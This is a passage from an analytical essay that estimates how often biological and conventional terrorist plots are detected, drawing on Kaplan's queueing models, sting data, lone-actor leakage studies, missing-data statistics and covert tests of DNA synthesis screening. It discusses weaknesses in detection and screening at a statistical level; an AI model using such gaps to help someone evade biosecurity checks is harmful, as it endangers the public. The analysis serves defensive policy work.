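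A recent death in Siberia shows how little outsiders can establish without the host government's help. A technician at an anti-plague institute in Irkutsk died of severe pneumonia on 2 October 2026. A biodefence expert told Young (2026), in *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague*, that such institutes help prevent outbreaks but also supported the Soviet weapons programmes. Russia reported that tests had found no plague and that there had been no laboratory accident. The World Health Organization asked five times for more detail and received only the public statement again, according to UNN's *The Russian Federation refused to disclose data to the WHO* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Wall Street Journal reporting.

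Fakti.bg's *Pneumonia death in Russia exposes weaknesses in health regulations* reported that the WHO found no sign that the illness had spread, but that the lack of a diagnosis limited its assessment. No public information links the death to weapons work. The death shouldn't be counted as a detected programme just because it resembles Sverdlovsk, and there is too little information to count it as a false alarm.

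### How much carries over to private plots

A government can employ trained scientists, give them a respectable reason to work with dangerous germs, and keep foreign investigators out. Its police also protect the project. These advantages should make a state programme harder to discover in any given year than a private one of the same size.

State programmes are rarely the same size as private plots, and they last much longer. Suppose a secret project has a 5% chance of exposure each year. Over fifteen years, its chance of exposure is 54%. For a project that finishes in one year to face the same overall risk, its chance of exposure that year would have to be almost eleven times as high. Private plots may well be easier to spot, but we can't tell from the record of state programmes whether the difference is that large.

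Insiders were crucial to exposing the Soviet and Iraqi programmes and the Rajneeshee attack, but a person working alone has no colleagues who might defect. Insiders can also lie, as Curveball did, so a system that relies on them needs a way to check what they report.

Some of these differences make detection more likely and others make it less likely, and I don't expect them to cancel out exactly. The state record is most useful for showing that a large biological project may not come to light quickly. It is much weaker evidence about whether a lone person working for a few months would be detected.

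The record doesn't give a detection rate for states themselves either. All three programmes in the table are there because they eventually came to light. Adding the open cases doesn't help, since nobody can say for certain which of them are real. The rate would also depend on whether it counts as detection to suspect a programme but badly misjudge its size, as US agencies did with Iraq before 1991.

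Judging roughly from the record, states have hidden biological weapons programmes for years to decades. Serious suspicion of Soviet cheating took about five years to become public, and confirmation took between ten and seventeen years in the three known cases. The disputed Chinese case would run to several decades. This range may be too short, because it excludes programmes that nobody has discovered.

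## What share of conventional terrorist plots is stopped in time?

This section looks at plots with bombs and guns, which are far more common, because past biological plots and state programmes don't yield a detection rate. A widely used figure for the share stopped in the United States is 80%. It comes from 35 jihadi plots in the decade after 11 September 2001, of which 28 ended in arrests and 7 in an attempted or completed attack.

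### The 35 plots

The list comes from *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States* (Kaplan, 2012). Edward Kaplan, a Yale professor who applies mathematics to intelligence work, compiled it mainly to learn how long plots last, but it also includes how they ended.

Kaplan started with a New York University database of 1,054 federal terrorism prosecutions up to June 2011. Just over half involved jihadi ideas, but most of those defendants had no link to a specific plot against the United States, and many faced charges of giving money, goods or services to terrorist groups. He found only 26 cases that involved plans to attack Americans, and nine more in a second list of plots.

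Kaplan left out plans that were too vague. In his lecture slides, *Terror Queues* (2026), he thanks a New York police official for help in eliminating "campfire plots" and "let's play Jihadi" plots. Leaving these out lowers the share stopped, because vague plots that reach a court have nearly always ended in an arrest. Including ten more of them would have raised the share from 80% to 84%.

The seven attacks include the 2009 shootings at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, which killed 13 people, but also the shoe bomb, the underwear bomb and the Times Square car bomb, which killed nobody. The share of plots that killed no one is therefore higher than the 80% that the authorities stopped before an attack.

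Thirty-five plots is a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of all such plots, a standard 95% interval around the 80% estimate would run from about 64% to 90%. Between 10% and 36% of plots could then get through, and expected harm would be more than three times as high at the top of that range as at the bottom.

Kevin Strom and his colleagues also found that the police had stopped about 80% of planned attacks between 1999 and 2009. This supports Kaplan's estimate less than an independent study would, because Kaplan's second list came from Strom's study and the two samples overlap.

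Kaplan also excluded plots that fizzled out on their own, so his 80% corresponds to the 76% in the invented example at the start, which left out such silent failures, rather than to the 38% that included them.

### How long plots last

A plot's exact start is hard to determine, so Kaplan used court records to find the earliest and latest plausible start dates for 30 of the 35 plots. In the plot against Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, the suspects practised with firearms in January 2006. In August, one of them scouted the base with an informant and told the informant he wanted to hit a heavy concentration of soldiers. Kaplan assumed that the plot began between those two dates. The suspects were arrested in May 2007.

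After adjusting for plots that his study period cut off, he estimated that the average plot lasted 270 days, with a standard error of about 40 days. He estimated that 95% of plots lasted between 33 and 750 days.

To estimate how many plots were active at once, Kaplan used Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues:

**plots under way = plots started per year × average duration in years**

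The average number of plots under way at any time is the number that start each year multiplied by how many years each lasts. Similarly, if ten customers an hour enter a café and each stays for half an hour, it has five customers in it on average. There were 35 plots in 9.8 years, or about 3.6 a year, and multiplying by 0.74 years (270 days) gives 2.6 plots under way at any time. Kaplan's slides give 7 as a conservative upper limit on the actual number.

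Little's law applies whether plots end in arrests or attacks, so it can't provide a detection rate. It also can't show whether the police are the reason for the low number. Kaplan's slides mention both possibilities, that the country spends too much on a small threat or that the threat is small because of the spending.

### Plots as customers

Kaplan's earlier paper *Terror Queues* (2010), which shares its title with the slides, models the link between policing and the detection rate. It treats plots as customers and undercover agents or informants as staff. Unlike staff in a shop, they have to look for the customers, who don't want to be found. A customer arrives when someone starts a plot. Service begins when an agent detects the plot and ends when the authorities stop it. An attack corresponds to a customer who gives up waiting and leaves.

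In Kaplan's worked example, terrorists start 100 plots a year, and an undetected plot takes a year on average to carry out. Each of the 30 agents, when free, detects any given plot at a rate of 0.1 a year, then spends about three months on it until the arrest. Once the system settles down, about 15 agents are free at any time. Together they detect a given plot at a rate of 1.5 a year, while the plotters carry it out at a rate of 1 a year. Detection therefore comes first in 1.5 out of 2.5 cases, or 60%.

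With 60 agents, Kaplan's equations imply that agents would stop 80% of plots. The odds of stopping a plot more than double, from 1.5:1 to 4:1, because most of the additional agents are free to search, and the number of busy agents rises only from 15 to 20.

*Terror Queues* also includes a version of the model in which false alarms can lower the detection rate because agents waste time on fake plots. It uses suicide bombings in Israel as an example. Between 2000 and 2007, Israeli forces stopped an average of 66 bombings a year and failed to stop 19, so they stopped 78%. The figure of 66 comes from unpublished security agency data, so outsiders can't check how advanced those plans were. Kaplan assumed, for illustration, that only a tenth of the plots that agents pursued to the end were real. Under his assumptions, fake plots occupied 37 of 50 teams on average.

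The FBI faces a similar problem. A Justice Department audit quoted in Kaplan's slides found that the bureau recorded about 108,000 potential terrorist threats between July 2004 and November 2007, and that the overwhelming majority had no connection to terrorism. With so many false leads, more tips help only if someone has time to sort them.

### Why doubling the agents gives 89%

Kaplan estimated that doubling the number of FBI agents would raise the detection rate from 80% to 89%, according to a blog post about his talk published by IIASA, a research institute in Austria. A very simple model gives the same answer.

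Suppose that only two things can end a plot. The authorities detect it at a rate δ, or the plotters carry it out at a rate μ. In any short period, the chance of detection is proportional to δ and the chance of an attack is proportional to μ. If the plot ends in that period, the chance that detection ended it is δ divided by the sum of the two rates. When both rates are constant, this is true of every period, so it is true of the plot as a whole:

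**d = δ / (δ + μ)**

The odds that the authorities stop the plot are then δ to μ. A detection rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Doubling δ raises the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%, and doubling it again raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%. Each doubling cuts the pass-through rate by somewhat less than half, and *d* never reaches 100%.

Like Kaplan's 2010 model, the formula assumes that the authorities stop every plot they detect. If they sometimes ignore a good tip or act too late, the true *d* is lower.

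In a post for Oxford University Press, Kaplan also compared the cost of agents with the deaths and injuries they prevent, and estimated that the optimal number for the United States was 2,080. The FBI had 2,398 agents working on terrorism in 2004. Kaplan's calculation used the number of casualties in typical terrorist attacks, so we can't use it to judge how much detection would be worth paying for if an attack might start an epidemic.

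### If the rates are not constant

A constant rate means that an ongoing plot is equally likely to end on any given day, however long it has been running. Real plots don't seem to work like that. Kaplan compared a constant-rate model of plot durations with a two-stage model, in which the plotters first choose a target and method and then arrange the attack. The two-stage model fitted his data clearly better, and an improvement that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the constant-rate model were right.

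The formula still holds if the detection and attack rates rise and fall together, as Kaplan (2015) assumed in *Socially efficient detection of terror plots*. The reasoning is that plotters become more active as an attack approaches, which gives agents more to notice. If the detection rate is always four times the attack rate, the odds of detection before an attack stay at 4 to 1 however much both rates change. Doubling the detection rate still raises *d* to 89%. Kaplan reports that the American data are consistent with this assumption.

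The result is different if every plot takes the same fixed time and faces a constant risk of detection. If 20% of plots get through, doubling the risk is like making each plot survive the original risk twice, so only 20% of 20%, or 4%, get through. The detection rate rises to 96% instead of 89%. Expected harm is almost three times as high at the 89% rate, because 11% of plots get through rather than 4%.

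The choice of assumption also determines whether speeding up a plot, as AI might, makes it less likely to be detected. With a constant detection rate, halving the time needed for an attack halves the odds of detection from 4:1 to 2:1, and *d* drops to 67%. If detection depends on activity, as Kaplan supposes, speed may make no difference, because the plotters do the same noticeable things in fewer days. Kaplan's evidence comes mostly from bombings and shootings, and a laboratory project might attract attention at quite different stages.

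The constant-rate formula gives another reason for caution about the 80%. If plots last 270 days on average and only a fifth end in attacks, attacks happen at a rate of one per 1,350 days of plotting. Without the police, the average plot would take 3.7 years to carry out. That is a long time for a shooting or a homemade bomb, given that Kaplan assumed three months for suicide bombings in Israel. One possible explanation is that many of the Americans whom police arrested were not close to attacking anyone.

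### Stings and the stopped share

In October 2012, Quazi Mohammad Rezwanul Ahsan Nafis parked a van beside the New York Federal Reserve Bank and tried to set off what he thought was a 1,000-pound bomb. It was a fake that FBI agents posing as jihadists had supplied after months of contact with him. Most datasets would count this as a stopped plot, but it's unclear whether he would ever have had a bomb without the FBI.

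*American jihadi terrorism* (Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues, 2016) covers 271 deadly attacks and unsuccessful plots in the United States between 1990 and 2014. Federal undercover agents took part in 42% of the unsuccessful plots, and confidential informants in more than 64%. Many of these plots may have involved both.

Stings could inflate the share of plots that are stopped. Suppose that the same percentages apply to Kaplan's 28 stopped plots, and that none of the plots with an undercover agent would have existed without the agent. That leaves about 16 real stopped plots, and the share stopped falls from 80% to 70%. If we remove the plots with informants instead, the share falls to 59%.

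These corrections are probably too large. An agent may join a case because a relative or neighbour reported a real danger, and a man willing to detonate a van bomb might have found another way to kill people. But catching someone who needs months of help from the FBI is weak evidence about how often the police catch people who don't need that help.

In the same study, the unsuccessful share rose from 67% in 1995–2000 (two deadly attacks and four unsuccessful plots) to 96% in 2006–2010 (five deadly attacks and 109 unsuccessful plots), yet deadly attacks became more frequent. After 2001 the FBI had new powers and made preventing terrorism its top priority, so it probably found plots that would have gone unrecorded in the 1990s. The threat may also have grown enormously, with the police stopping nearly all of it.

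The study's unsuccessful plots include attacks that failed and plans that the plotters abandoned, so neither percentage is a detection rate in the sense used here. The data also stop in 2014, so they can't show how well the police do now.

There is some evidence that the plotters who failed were less capable. People involved in unsuccessful plots tended to have less education than the killers, and 38% of them had been arrested before, compared with 20% of the killers. Gruenewald and colleagues doubted that the two groups were the same kind of terrorist. If they are right, detecting 80% of plots would remove less than 80% of the danger.

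### People who work alone

Many worries about AI involve one person doing what once took a team. Most of the plots in Kaplan's sample were the work of individuals or small groups, so it is more relevant than a list of al-Qaeda operations would be. But in Strom's study, lone jihadi attackers succeeded relatively more often than groups, so 80% may be too high an estimate of the share of their plots that are stopped.

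Lone plotters may still give themselves away by talking, which researchers call *leakage*. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) summarises several earlier studies, including one by Paul Gill and colleagues of 119 people who carried out or planned lone attacks, and another by Gill and the psychologist Reid Meloy. A study by the British defence think tank RUSI (2016) looked at changes in behaviour as well as talk. The results depend heavily on what the researchers counted.

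| Study | What the researchers counted | Share of lone actors |
|---|---|---|
| Schuurman and colleagues | Told others about their extremist views | 86% |
| Meloy and Gill | Leakage, as one item on a risk checklist | 85% |
| Gill and colleagues | Others knew about their extremist beliefs | 79% |
| Gill and colleagues | Family or friends knew that they intended terrorism | 64% |
| Gill and colleagues | Others knew specifics of their preparations | 58% |
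| RUSI | Their behaviour changed | 34% |

The 58% figure is the most useful one for estimating detection. Many people hold extremist views without planning an attack, so knowing someone's beliefs gives the police little to act on.

Leakage often comes early enough to be useful. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2017) examined 55 lone actors and found that they generally revealed their motives or capabilities months or even years before an attack.

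Even so, someone has to report what they hear. If 58% of plotters revealed specifics and half of their listeners went to the police, leakage would expose only 29% of plots. The one-half is invented, but the real share can't be 100%, because in the Las Vegas ricin case the man's cousin knew about the poison and told no one in authority.

In Rose and Morrison's own study of 31 American plots inspired by Islamic State, the plotters tended to express general support for the group publicly, in writing and online. They more often shared their intentions and plans in conversation with people they believed were fellow sympathisers, who are presumably the least likely to call the police, unless one of them is an informant. Everyone in the sample had been convicted, so the study can't show how much people reveal when they are never caught.

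Talk is only one way plots come to light. Gruenewald and colleagues cite research that credits public tips or informants with stopping about 40% of terrorist plots, and investigations of routine crimes with stopping nearly 20%. The second figure suggests that the ricin discoveries that began with a foreclosure or a report of gunshots were not so unusual.

### Bombs and laboratory supplies

Bomb-makers may be easier to notice than people making biological weapons, which is another reason to doubt that the 80% figure applies to biology. The European Union, for example, restricts private purchases of some ingredients for explosives and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions. Ordinary laboratory supplies have many more legitimate uses, and most of these supplies get less scrutiny.

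The American data are consistent with this but don't prove it. Bombs featured in 67% of the unsuccessful plots in Gruenewald and colleagues' study but in only 8% of the deadly attacks, not counting the 2002 Beltway sniper shootings. Most of the killers used guns. Close monitoring of bomb materials could explain the difference, but so could the fact that homemade bombs often don't work, or that undercover agents sometimes supply a fake one, as they did to Nafis.

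Biological plots might also take longer, which would give people more time to notice them. In the simple formula, *d* depends only on the ratio of δ to μ. If a laboratory plotter attracted half as much attention per month as a bomb-maker but needed twice as long, *d* would still be 80%. If he attracted a quarter as much attention and needed twice as long, the odds would fall to 2 to 1 and *d* to 67%. Nobody has measured δ or μ for biological plots.

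## How can a rate be estimated when unseen attempts leave no record?

Kaplan's 80% is 28 stopped plots divided by 35 known ones, and neither number includes silent failures. Statisticians have several ways to account for missing cases, but each needs some information about those cases, and very little exists for biological plots.

### What the interval leaves out

The first step is to assume that the 35 plots were all there were. A Beta-binomial estimate, a common way to turn such a count into a range, treats each plot as having the same unknown chance *d* of being stopped and calculates how plausible each value of *d* is. The calculation needs a starting assumption, usually the Jeffreys prior, which has little influence on the result and amounts to adding half a case to both the stopped and unstopped counts. The estimate is then 28.5 / 36, or 79%, with a 95% credible interval of roughly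 65% to 90%.

Now add some silent failures. Nobody knows how many there were, so the numbers in the first column are invented.

| Silent failures added to the 35 plots | Share that outsiders stopped | Share that never reached an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 7 | 67% | 83% |
| 35 | 40% | 90% |
| 105 | 20% | 95% |

If another 35 attempts failed silently, outsiders stopped 40% of all attempts, which is far below the bottom of the interval. The interval covers only chance error, which is how far luck could have moved the result if the 35 recorded plots were a fair sample of all plots. A sample of 350 recorded plots in the same proportions would narrow the interval to about 76% to 84%, but it would still leave out the silent failures.

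Rates of 40% and 80% are equally alarming here, because there were seven attacks either way. But mixing the two ways of counting can give a wrong answer. If there were 70 attempts and outsiders stopped 28 (40%), then 42 went ahead undisturbed and 7 of those, or one in six, reached an attack. Multiplying 70 by the 60% that outsiders didn't stop, and then by one-sixth, gives the correct answer, 7.

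But an analyst might ask biologists how often people who try would succeed, be told one in six, and then take the 80% from court records. The estimate would then be 70 × 1/6 × 0.20, about 2.3 attacks, which is a third of the true number. Silent failures lower this estimate twice, because they reduce the chance of success and because the 80% leaves them out.

Database categories can cause a similar mistake. In 2013 START counted 74 incidents involving biological agents between 1990 and 2011. The perpetrators expressed interest or plotted in 22% of them, tried to acquire an agent in 44%, made threats in 8% and used an agent in 26%. These categories record how far the perpetrators got but not who, if anyone, stopped them, so the share of incidents without use (74%) is not a detection rate.

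### How many attempts are missing?

The clearest indication comes from ricin. Righetti counts about eight public ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some experts told Righetti that the true "intention rate" was more than ten a year, over thirty times as high.

Ten people a year intending to make ricin would be 250 over 25 years, and the eight public cases are 3% of that. But some of those people may never have tried. If only one in ten did, there were 25 attempts, and about a third of them became public. So even if the experts are right about intent, the public record could contain anything from a small fraction to a large share of the attempts. Their estimate could also be wrong, because it is a judgement and not a count.

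The figure of eight depends on which cases one includes. Adding threats and people who had no known target would roughly double it. *Extremists and the Ricin Threat*, by the ADL, a US organisation that monitors extremism, traces the ricin letters of spring 2013 to at least three unrelated cases. None of the suspects seemed to hold an extreme ideology, so a terrorism database could properly leave these cases out, while a list of poisonings would include them.

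Some of the missing cases are probably arrests. State and local police have no duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they handle themselves, according to the FBI and Department of Homeland Security's *Strategic Intelligence Assessment and Data on Domestic Terrorism* (2022). The report covers domestic terrorism in general, but a county sheriff's ricin arrest could go uncounted in the same way. *d* would be 90% (63 of 70) if the 35 plots missing from Kaplan's list were all unreported arrests, and 40% (28 of 70) if they were all silent failures.

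Official definitions make attempts that fail unnoticed especially likely to be left out. The FBI and DHS define a disrupted plot as one that could have led to an incident if law enforcement had not intervened. This excludes plots that collapsed by themselves, while "could have" is a fairly easy test for interrupted plots to pass. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding and Conceptualizing Domestic Terrorism* describes data on incidents, investigations and arrests as a limited guide to the size of the threat.

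There is also good reason to expect many silent failures, because people give up. Righetti estimates that of people who work on a biological weapon for at least a month, about 32% would be willing to continue for three months and 8% for a year. The estimate combines terrorist case studies with a survey, and Righetti checked it against data on diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. The estimate is rough, and the one-year figure could be anywhere from 2% to 30%.

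If a weapon takes a year to make, the central estimate implies that 92 of every 100 such people would quit before finishing, even if nobody interfered. If outsiders stopped the other eight but caught none of the quitters before they quit, *d* would be 8%. It would be 100% if only people who lasted a year were counted. The value of *d* can therefore depend more on how much effort qualifies as an attempt than on what the police do.

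Databases contain few "proto-plots", or plans at a very early stage. START's database has only three, and Righetti thinks that number is too low.

Other cases are missing only because no one has discovered them yet. The Ohio ricin sat in its can for ten years before anyone found it, so a list compiled in the ninth year would have omitted it. Righetti cites research in which lone attackers went an average of 1,900 days, or more than five years, between their first preparatory act and their arrest, so counts for recent years are probably incomplete. The average covers only people who were eventually arrested.

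### Bounds that assume nothing

The economist Charles Manski is known for a cautious approach to missing data: work out the answer under the most extreme assumptions about the missing cases, and report the whole range. If *r* is the share of attempts that are on record, and outsiders stopped 80% of those, then:

**0.8*r* ≤ *d* ≤ 0.8*r* + (1 − *r*)**

The lower limit applies if outsiders stopped none of the missing attempts, and the upper limit if they stopped all of them. If half of all attempts are on record, *d* is between 40% and 90%. If 3% are on record, as in the more extreme reading of the ricin figures, *d* is between 2% and 99%.

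The width of the range is always 1 − *r*, the share of attempts that are missing. Such a wide range is accurate but not very useful, and even calculating it requires a value for *r*, which nobody has. Without one, *d* could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The only way to narrow the range is to assume something about the missing cases. If half of all attempts are on record and at most a tenth of the others ended in unreported arrests, *d* is between 40% and 45%. This range is much narrower because of the "tenth", which is invented. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that are harder to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

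The bounds do help show which information is worth collecting. For example, a confidential survey of police forces about unreported arrests could lower the upper limit considerably, even if it found no silent failures.

### Comparing overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called capture-recapture, and it can also be applied to databases:

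**estimated total = (entries in list A × entries in list B) / entries in both**

Suppose one database lists 40 plots, another lists 30, and 20 appear in both. The second database contains half of the plots in the first. If its 30 plots are also half of all plots, the total is 60. Together the databases list 50 different plots, so about 10 are missing from both.

This works only if being on one list makes a plot no more likely to be on the other. Databases of terrorist plots often rely on the same court records and news reports, and sometimes on each other. The FBI and DHS run parallel counts of domestic terrorism, but DHS shares its results with the FBI. If 10 of the second database's 30 entries had been copied from the first, only 20 would be independent, and 10 of those would also be in the first. The estimated total would then be 40 × 20 / 10, or 80, and the number missing from both would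 be 30 instead of 10.

Different definitions cause the opposite error. The FBI can count an ideologically driven crime that DHS leaves out because it endangered neither human life nor critical infrastructure. In the lists, a case that DHS excluded on purpose looks the same as one it missed, so the estimated total is too high.

With three or more lists, statisticians can correct for some of this dependence, but not for attempts that had no chance of being on any list. Capture-recapture might give a reasonable estimate of how many arrests went unreported, because an arrest leaves paperwork that somebody could find. It would miss a man who bought some castor beans, lost interest and threw them away.

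### When nothing has happened

When the record contains no cases of an event, the rule of three gives an upper limit for its probability. If the event hasn't happened in *n* independent chances, its probability per chance is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is because an event with probability *p* fails to happen *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

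CNN (2013) reported that, since the September 11 attacks, US prosecutors had brought 207 indictments against extremists linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda over plots in the United States. None involved an attempt to make or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Under the rule, the underlying share is at most 3/207, or 1.4%.

This limit assumes 207 independent chances, but there were fewer, because several people are often indicted over one plot. If there were 70 separate plots, the limit would be 4.3%. The count of zero also depends on how cases are classified. US authorities arrested Jose Padilla in 2002 over an alleged plan for a radiological "dirty bomb", and Kaplan's list of 35 plots includes him under that name, although a jury later convicted him on other charges. Most importantly, everyone in the sample had been indicted, so the rule provides no information about plotters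 whom the authorities never found.

The same rule shows how much evidence we would need to claim a high detection rate. If outsiders had stopped 20 out of 20 attempts, as many as 15% could still get through in the long run. To be confident that no more than 1% get through, we would need about 300 attempts with no misses. START's database has only 130 entries since 1990 in which anyone sought a biological agent, and some of those people went on to use one.

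The lack of a catastrophe isn't very informative either. Nobody is known to have deliberately caused an epidemic with an engineered virus, but if we treat the past 50 years as 50 independent chances, the annual probability could still be as high as 6%. Righetti estimates that sufficiently capable AI systems could raise the annual chance of a lone attacker causing such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. The chance of going 50 years without one is 93% at the lower rate and 61% at the higher, so the historical record is only weak evidence for one rate over the other.

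### Asking experts

When data are missing, researchers often ask experts for estimates. In a structured elicitation, each expert privately answers the same precise question, giving a best guess and a range. The experts may then see each other's reasons and revise their answers. Some versions give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers.

Righetti drew on a survey of 46 subject-matter experts and 22 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Respondents disagreed by several orders of magnitude about how likely people with different training would be to succeed in the laboratory, even with the most extreme answers excluded.

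Some respondents may have misread the questions. One question asked what proportion of certain groups would spend at least a month of 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon, and two people's answers implied one in a thousand. Among the roughly 20 million science and engineering graduates in Righetti's model, that would be 20,000 people. Righetti called such figures absurd and treated the survey results on this point as an upper limit. Using the median answer limits the effect of a few misreadings, but doesn't correct for a mistaken belief that most respondents share.

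That is a serious risk here, because the experts all learned from roughly the same few cases. They also can't learn from their errors as weather forecasters do, because nobody finds out how many bioweapon attempts failed unseen. Access to secret files might help them account for unreported arrests, but those files don't record attempts that failed unnoticed. Elicitation can show how much informed people disagree and why, but it can't produce information that none of them has.

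### Tests with a known denominator

Covert tests avoid the problem of missing cases because the tester creates the cases. If a tester makes 60 suspicious but harmless purchases and suppliers flag 54, the tester knows the suppliers missed six. The detection rate is 90%, and the 95% interval of roughly 80% to 96% now covers most of the uncertainty about how that check handles that kind of purchase. Righetti thinks real-world tests of this kind could improve the estimates, particularly for synthesis screening.

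Tests are difficult to make realistic. Testers usually belong to a respectable organisation, so a supplier may have good reason to trust them. Righetti reports that after one test of DNA suppliers, an industry consortium objected that its members had shipped the order only because a trusted organisation had placed it. If the objection is right, the test underestimated how often those suppliers would refuse an order from a stranger.

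A test also covers only one check, while *d* depends on everything that might expose a plot. For example, a tester can place an order but can't stage a year of odd behaviour that might worry a relative. Combining tests of different checks requires an assumption about how often they catch the same plots. If one check catches 60% of plots and another catches 50%, together they catch 80% if they work independently, but only 60% if the second catches nothing that the first misses. The lower figure is quite likely if careless plotters fail both checks and careful ones pass both.

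### Capable plotters may be harder to catch

Even a complete list of attempts could give a misleading detection rate if outsiders mostly stop the ones that would have failed anyway. The relevant rate covers only attempts that would otherwise have worked.

Righetti took this into account after several reviewers pointed it out. Someone who can do difficult laboratory work is probably also more careful, persistent or determined than average, and these qualities help with the rest of a plot. Righetti therefore gave people with doctorates in laboratory biology a 65% chance of overcoming the practical obstacles, including detection, and everyone else a 26% chance. Both figures are judgements about people who have already succeeded in the laboratory.

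The table shows how much this can matter, using invented numbers.

| | Less capable plotters | More capable plotters | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Share that outsiders stop | 85% | 35% | 80% |
| Chance of working if not stopped | 1% | 40% | 4.9% on average |
| Expected number of working attacks | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Multiplying the averages in the last column gives 100 × 4.9% × 20%, or about one working attack. The true figure is 2.7, and nearly all of it comes from the ten capable plotters. To get the relevant detection rate, we have to weight each group by its chance of success:

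**relevant *d* = sum of (attempts × chance of working × share stopped) / sum of (attempts × chance of working)**

Here that is 2.2 / 4.9, or 44%, although outsiders stop 80% of all attempts. Catching more of the less capable plotters would raise the 80% but barely change the 44%.

The real link between skill and detection could be weaker. Righetti notes that if people succeed in the laboratory mostly through luck, their success is weak evidence of how good they are at anything else. Skilled people also tend to have colleagues, who may notice what they are doing. A software engineer's co-workers in Washington State became suspicious when they found documents about killing and poisons that he had printed at work. They told the FBI, and in 2003 a court convicted him over the ricin found in his office.

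The anthrax letters are evidence on the other side. The FBI's suspect was Bruce Ivins, a professional anthrax researcher, and nobody stopped the letters before they killed people. Gruenewald and colleagues found that unsuccessful terrorists had less education than those who killed, which also points this way, although the finding concerns mostly guns and bombs.

There are far too few capable biological plotters to measure their detection rate directly. If we counted the anthrax letters as the only clear case, and as one that was not stopped, the Jeffreys calculation would give an interval from almost 0% to about 85%. Covert tests by people with different levels of training could narrow part of that range, because the organisers would know the number of attempts and each tester's capability.

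## How often do checks on DNA orders, laboratories and outbreaks catch anything?

Companies that make DNA to order are the best-measured physical checkpoint that a biological plot might face, because testers have placed covert orders with them. There are no comparable figures for laboratory oversight, and outbreak surveillance is mostly relevant after an attack has begun.

Even a perfect check on DNA orders would have done little in the ten cases described earlier. Six involved ricin, which requires no synthetic DNA, and none of the ten was discovered through a DNA order. Screening mainly protects against attempts to build a germ from its genetic code, and the public record contains hardly any of those.

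### Who screens DNA orders

Biologists routinely order custom DNA online. A short piece can arrive within a day in many parts of the world, and a gene-length piece takes about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), a report from the US research consortium EBRC. In synthesis screening, the manufacturer compares the order with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, vets the customer, and then fills, delays or refuses it.

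Screening of DNA orders began voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists showed that they could make poliovirus chemically. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s. An industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, introduced common practices in 2009, and the US health department published recommendations a year later.

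Many major manufacturers now screen DNA orders voluntarily, but others don't, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out. About 34% of the world's providers are in China, so American rules alone would leave out a large part of the industry.

The consortium has long said that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This is little better than a guess. Manufacturers don't generally publish how much DNA they make, so outsiders can't check the total, and the industry has changed a good deal since the figure first circulated.

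Even an accurate figure for screened capacity would not measure the share of attempts that meet a check. Suppose one giant company made 80% of the world's DNA and nine small ones made the rest. If only the giant screened, screening would cover 80% of capacity but 10% of companies. Most ordinary customers would buy from the giant, but there is no reason to assume that plotters would choose suppliers the same way.

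Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, count companies instead. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the companies that screen, meeting these goals would give an order sent to a randomly chosen company a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of facing a working check. The current figure is presumably lower.

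The 72% also applies only to plots that involve ordering DNA. If 40% of attempts involved ordering DNA, a check that caught 72% of those would catch 29% of all attempts. The 40% is invented and may be too high, given the ricin cases.

### What the tests found

*The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2024) describes a test in which 36 of 38 providers, including 12 of 13 consortium members, shipped an order that should have raised concern. The consortium objected that the buyer was a known and trusted organisation.

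Tests of the software alone avoid that argument because they involve no customer. In October 2025, a study in *Science* described a gap that researchers had found in suppliers' screening software through computer-based tests. Screening companies wrote and shipped fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers reported that the updated programs still missed about 3% of the most worrying test sequences. That figure will soon be out of date, because biological design methods keep changing and the software has to change with them.

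A newer algorithm from Ben-Gurion University in Israel flagged every dangerous sequence in its developers' test data and raised no false alarms, according to a November 2026 Vietnamese news report, Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*. This is encouraging, but developers choose their own test data, and real orders are more varied. *Workshop Report Testing Sequence Screening* reports that experts at a 2022 meeting on such tests found many ways to define a "good enough" screening tool. They concluded that test sets could only be a starting point and could not certify a tool.

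False alarms matter because somebody has to look into each one. Suppose a manufacturer receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Even if the software never misses a dangerous order, the staff will have to find the malicious one among about 1,000 harmless ones. They may be in a hurry and reluctant to turn away paying customers. The error rate of the whole check therefore depends on the staff as well as the software, and software tests don't measure how well the staff judge flagged orders.

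Better public figures may be slow to appear, partly because results listed by company would help a plotter as well as anyone estimating *d*. Monrad and colleagues want companies and governments to limit what they disclose so that a bad actor can't easily tell which providers might let an order through. Testers could publish an average without naming companies, which would be enough for most estimates.

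### Refused orders and the law

If a manufacturer refuses an order and tells nobody, the police can't find out whether the customer gave up or tried something else. A refusal adds to *d* only if someone recognises that it stopped a plot, so reporting is nearly as important to the detection rate as screening.

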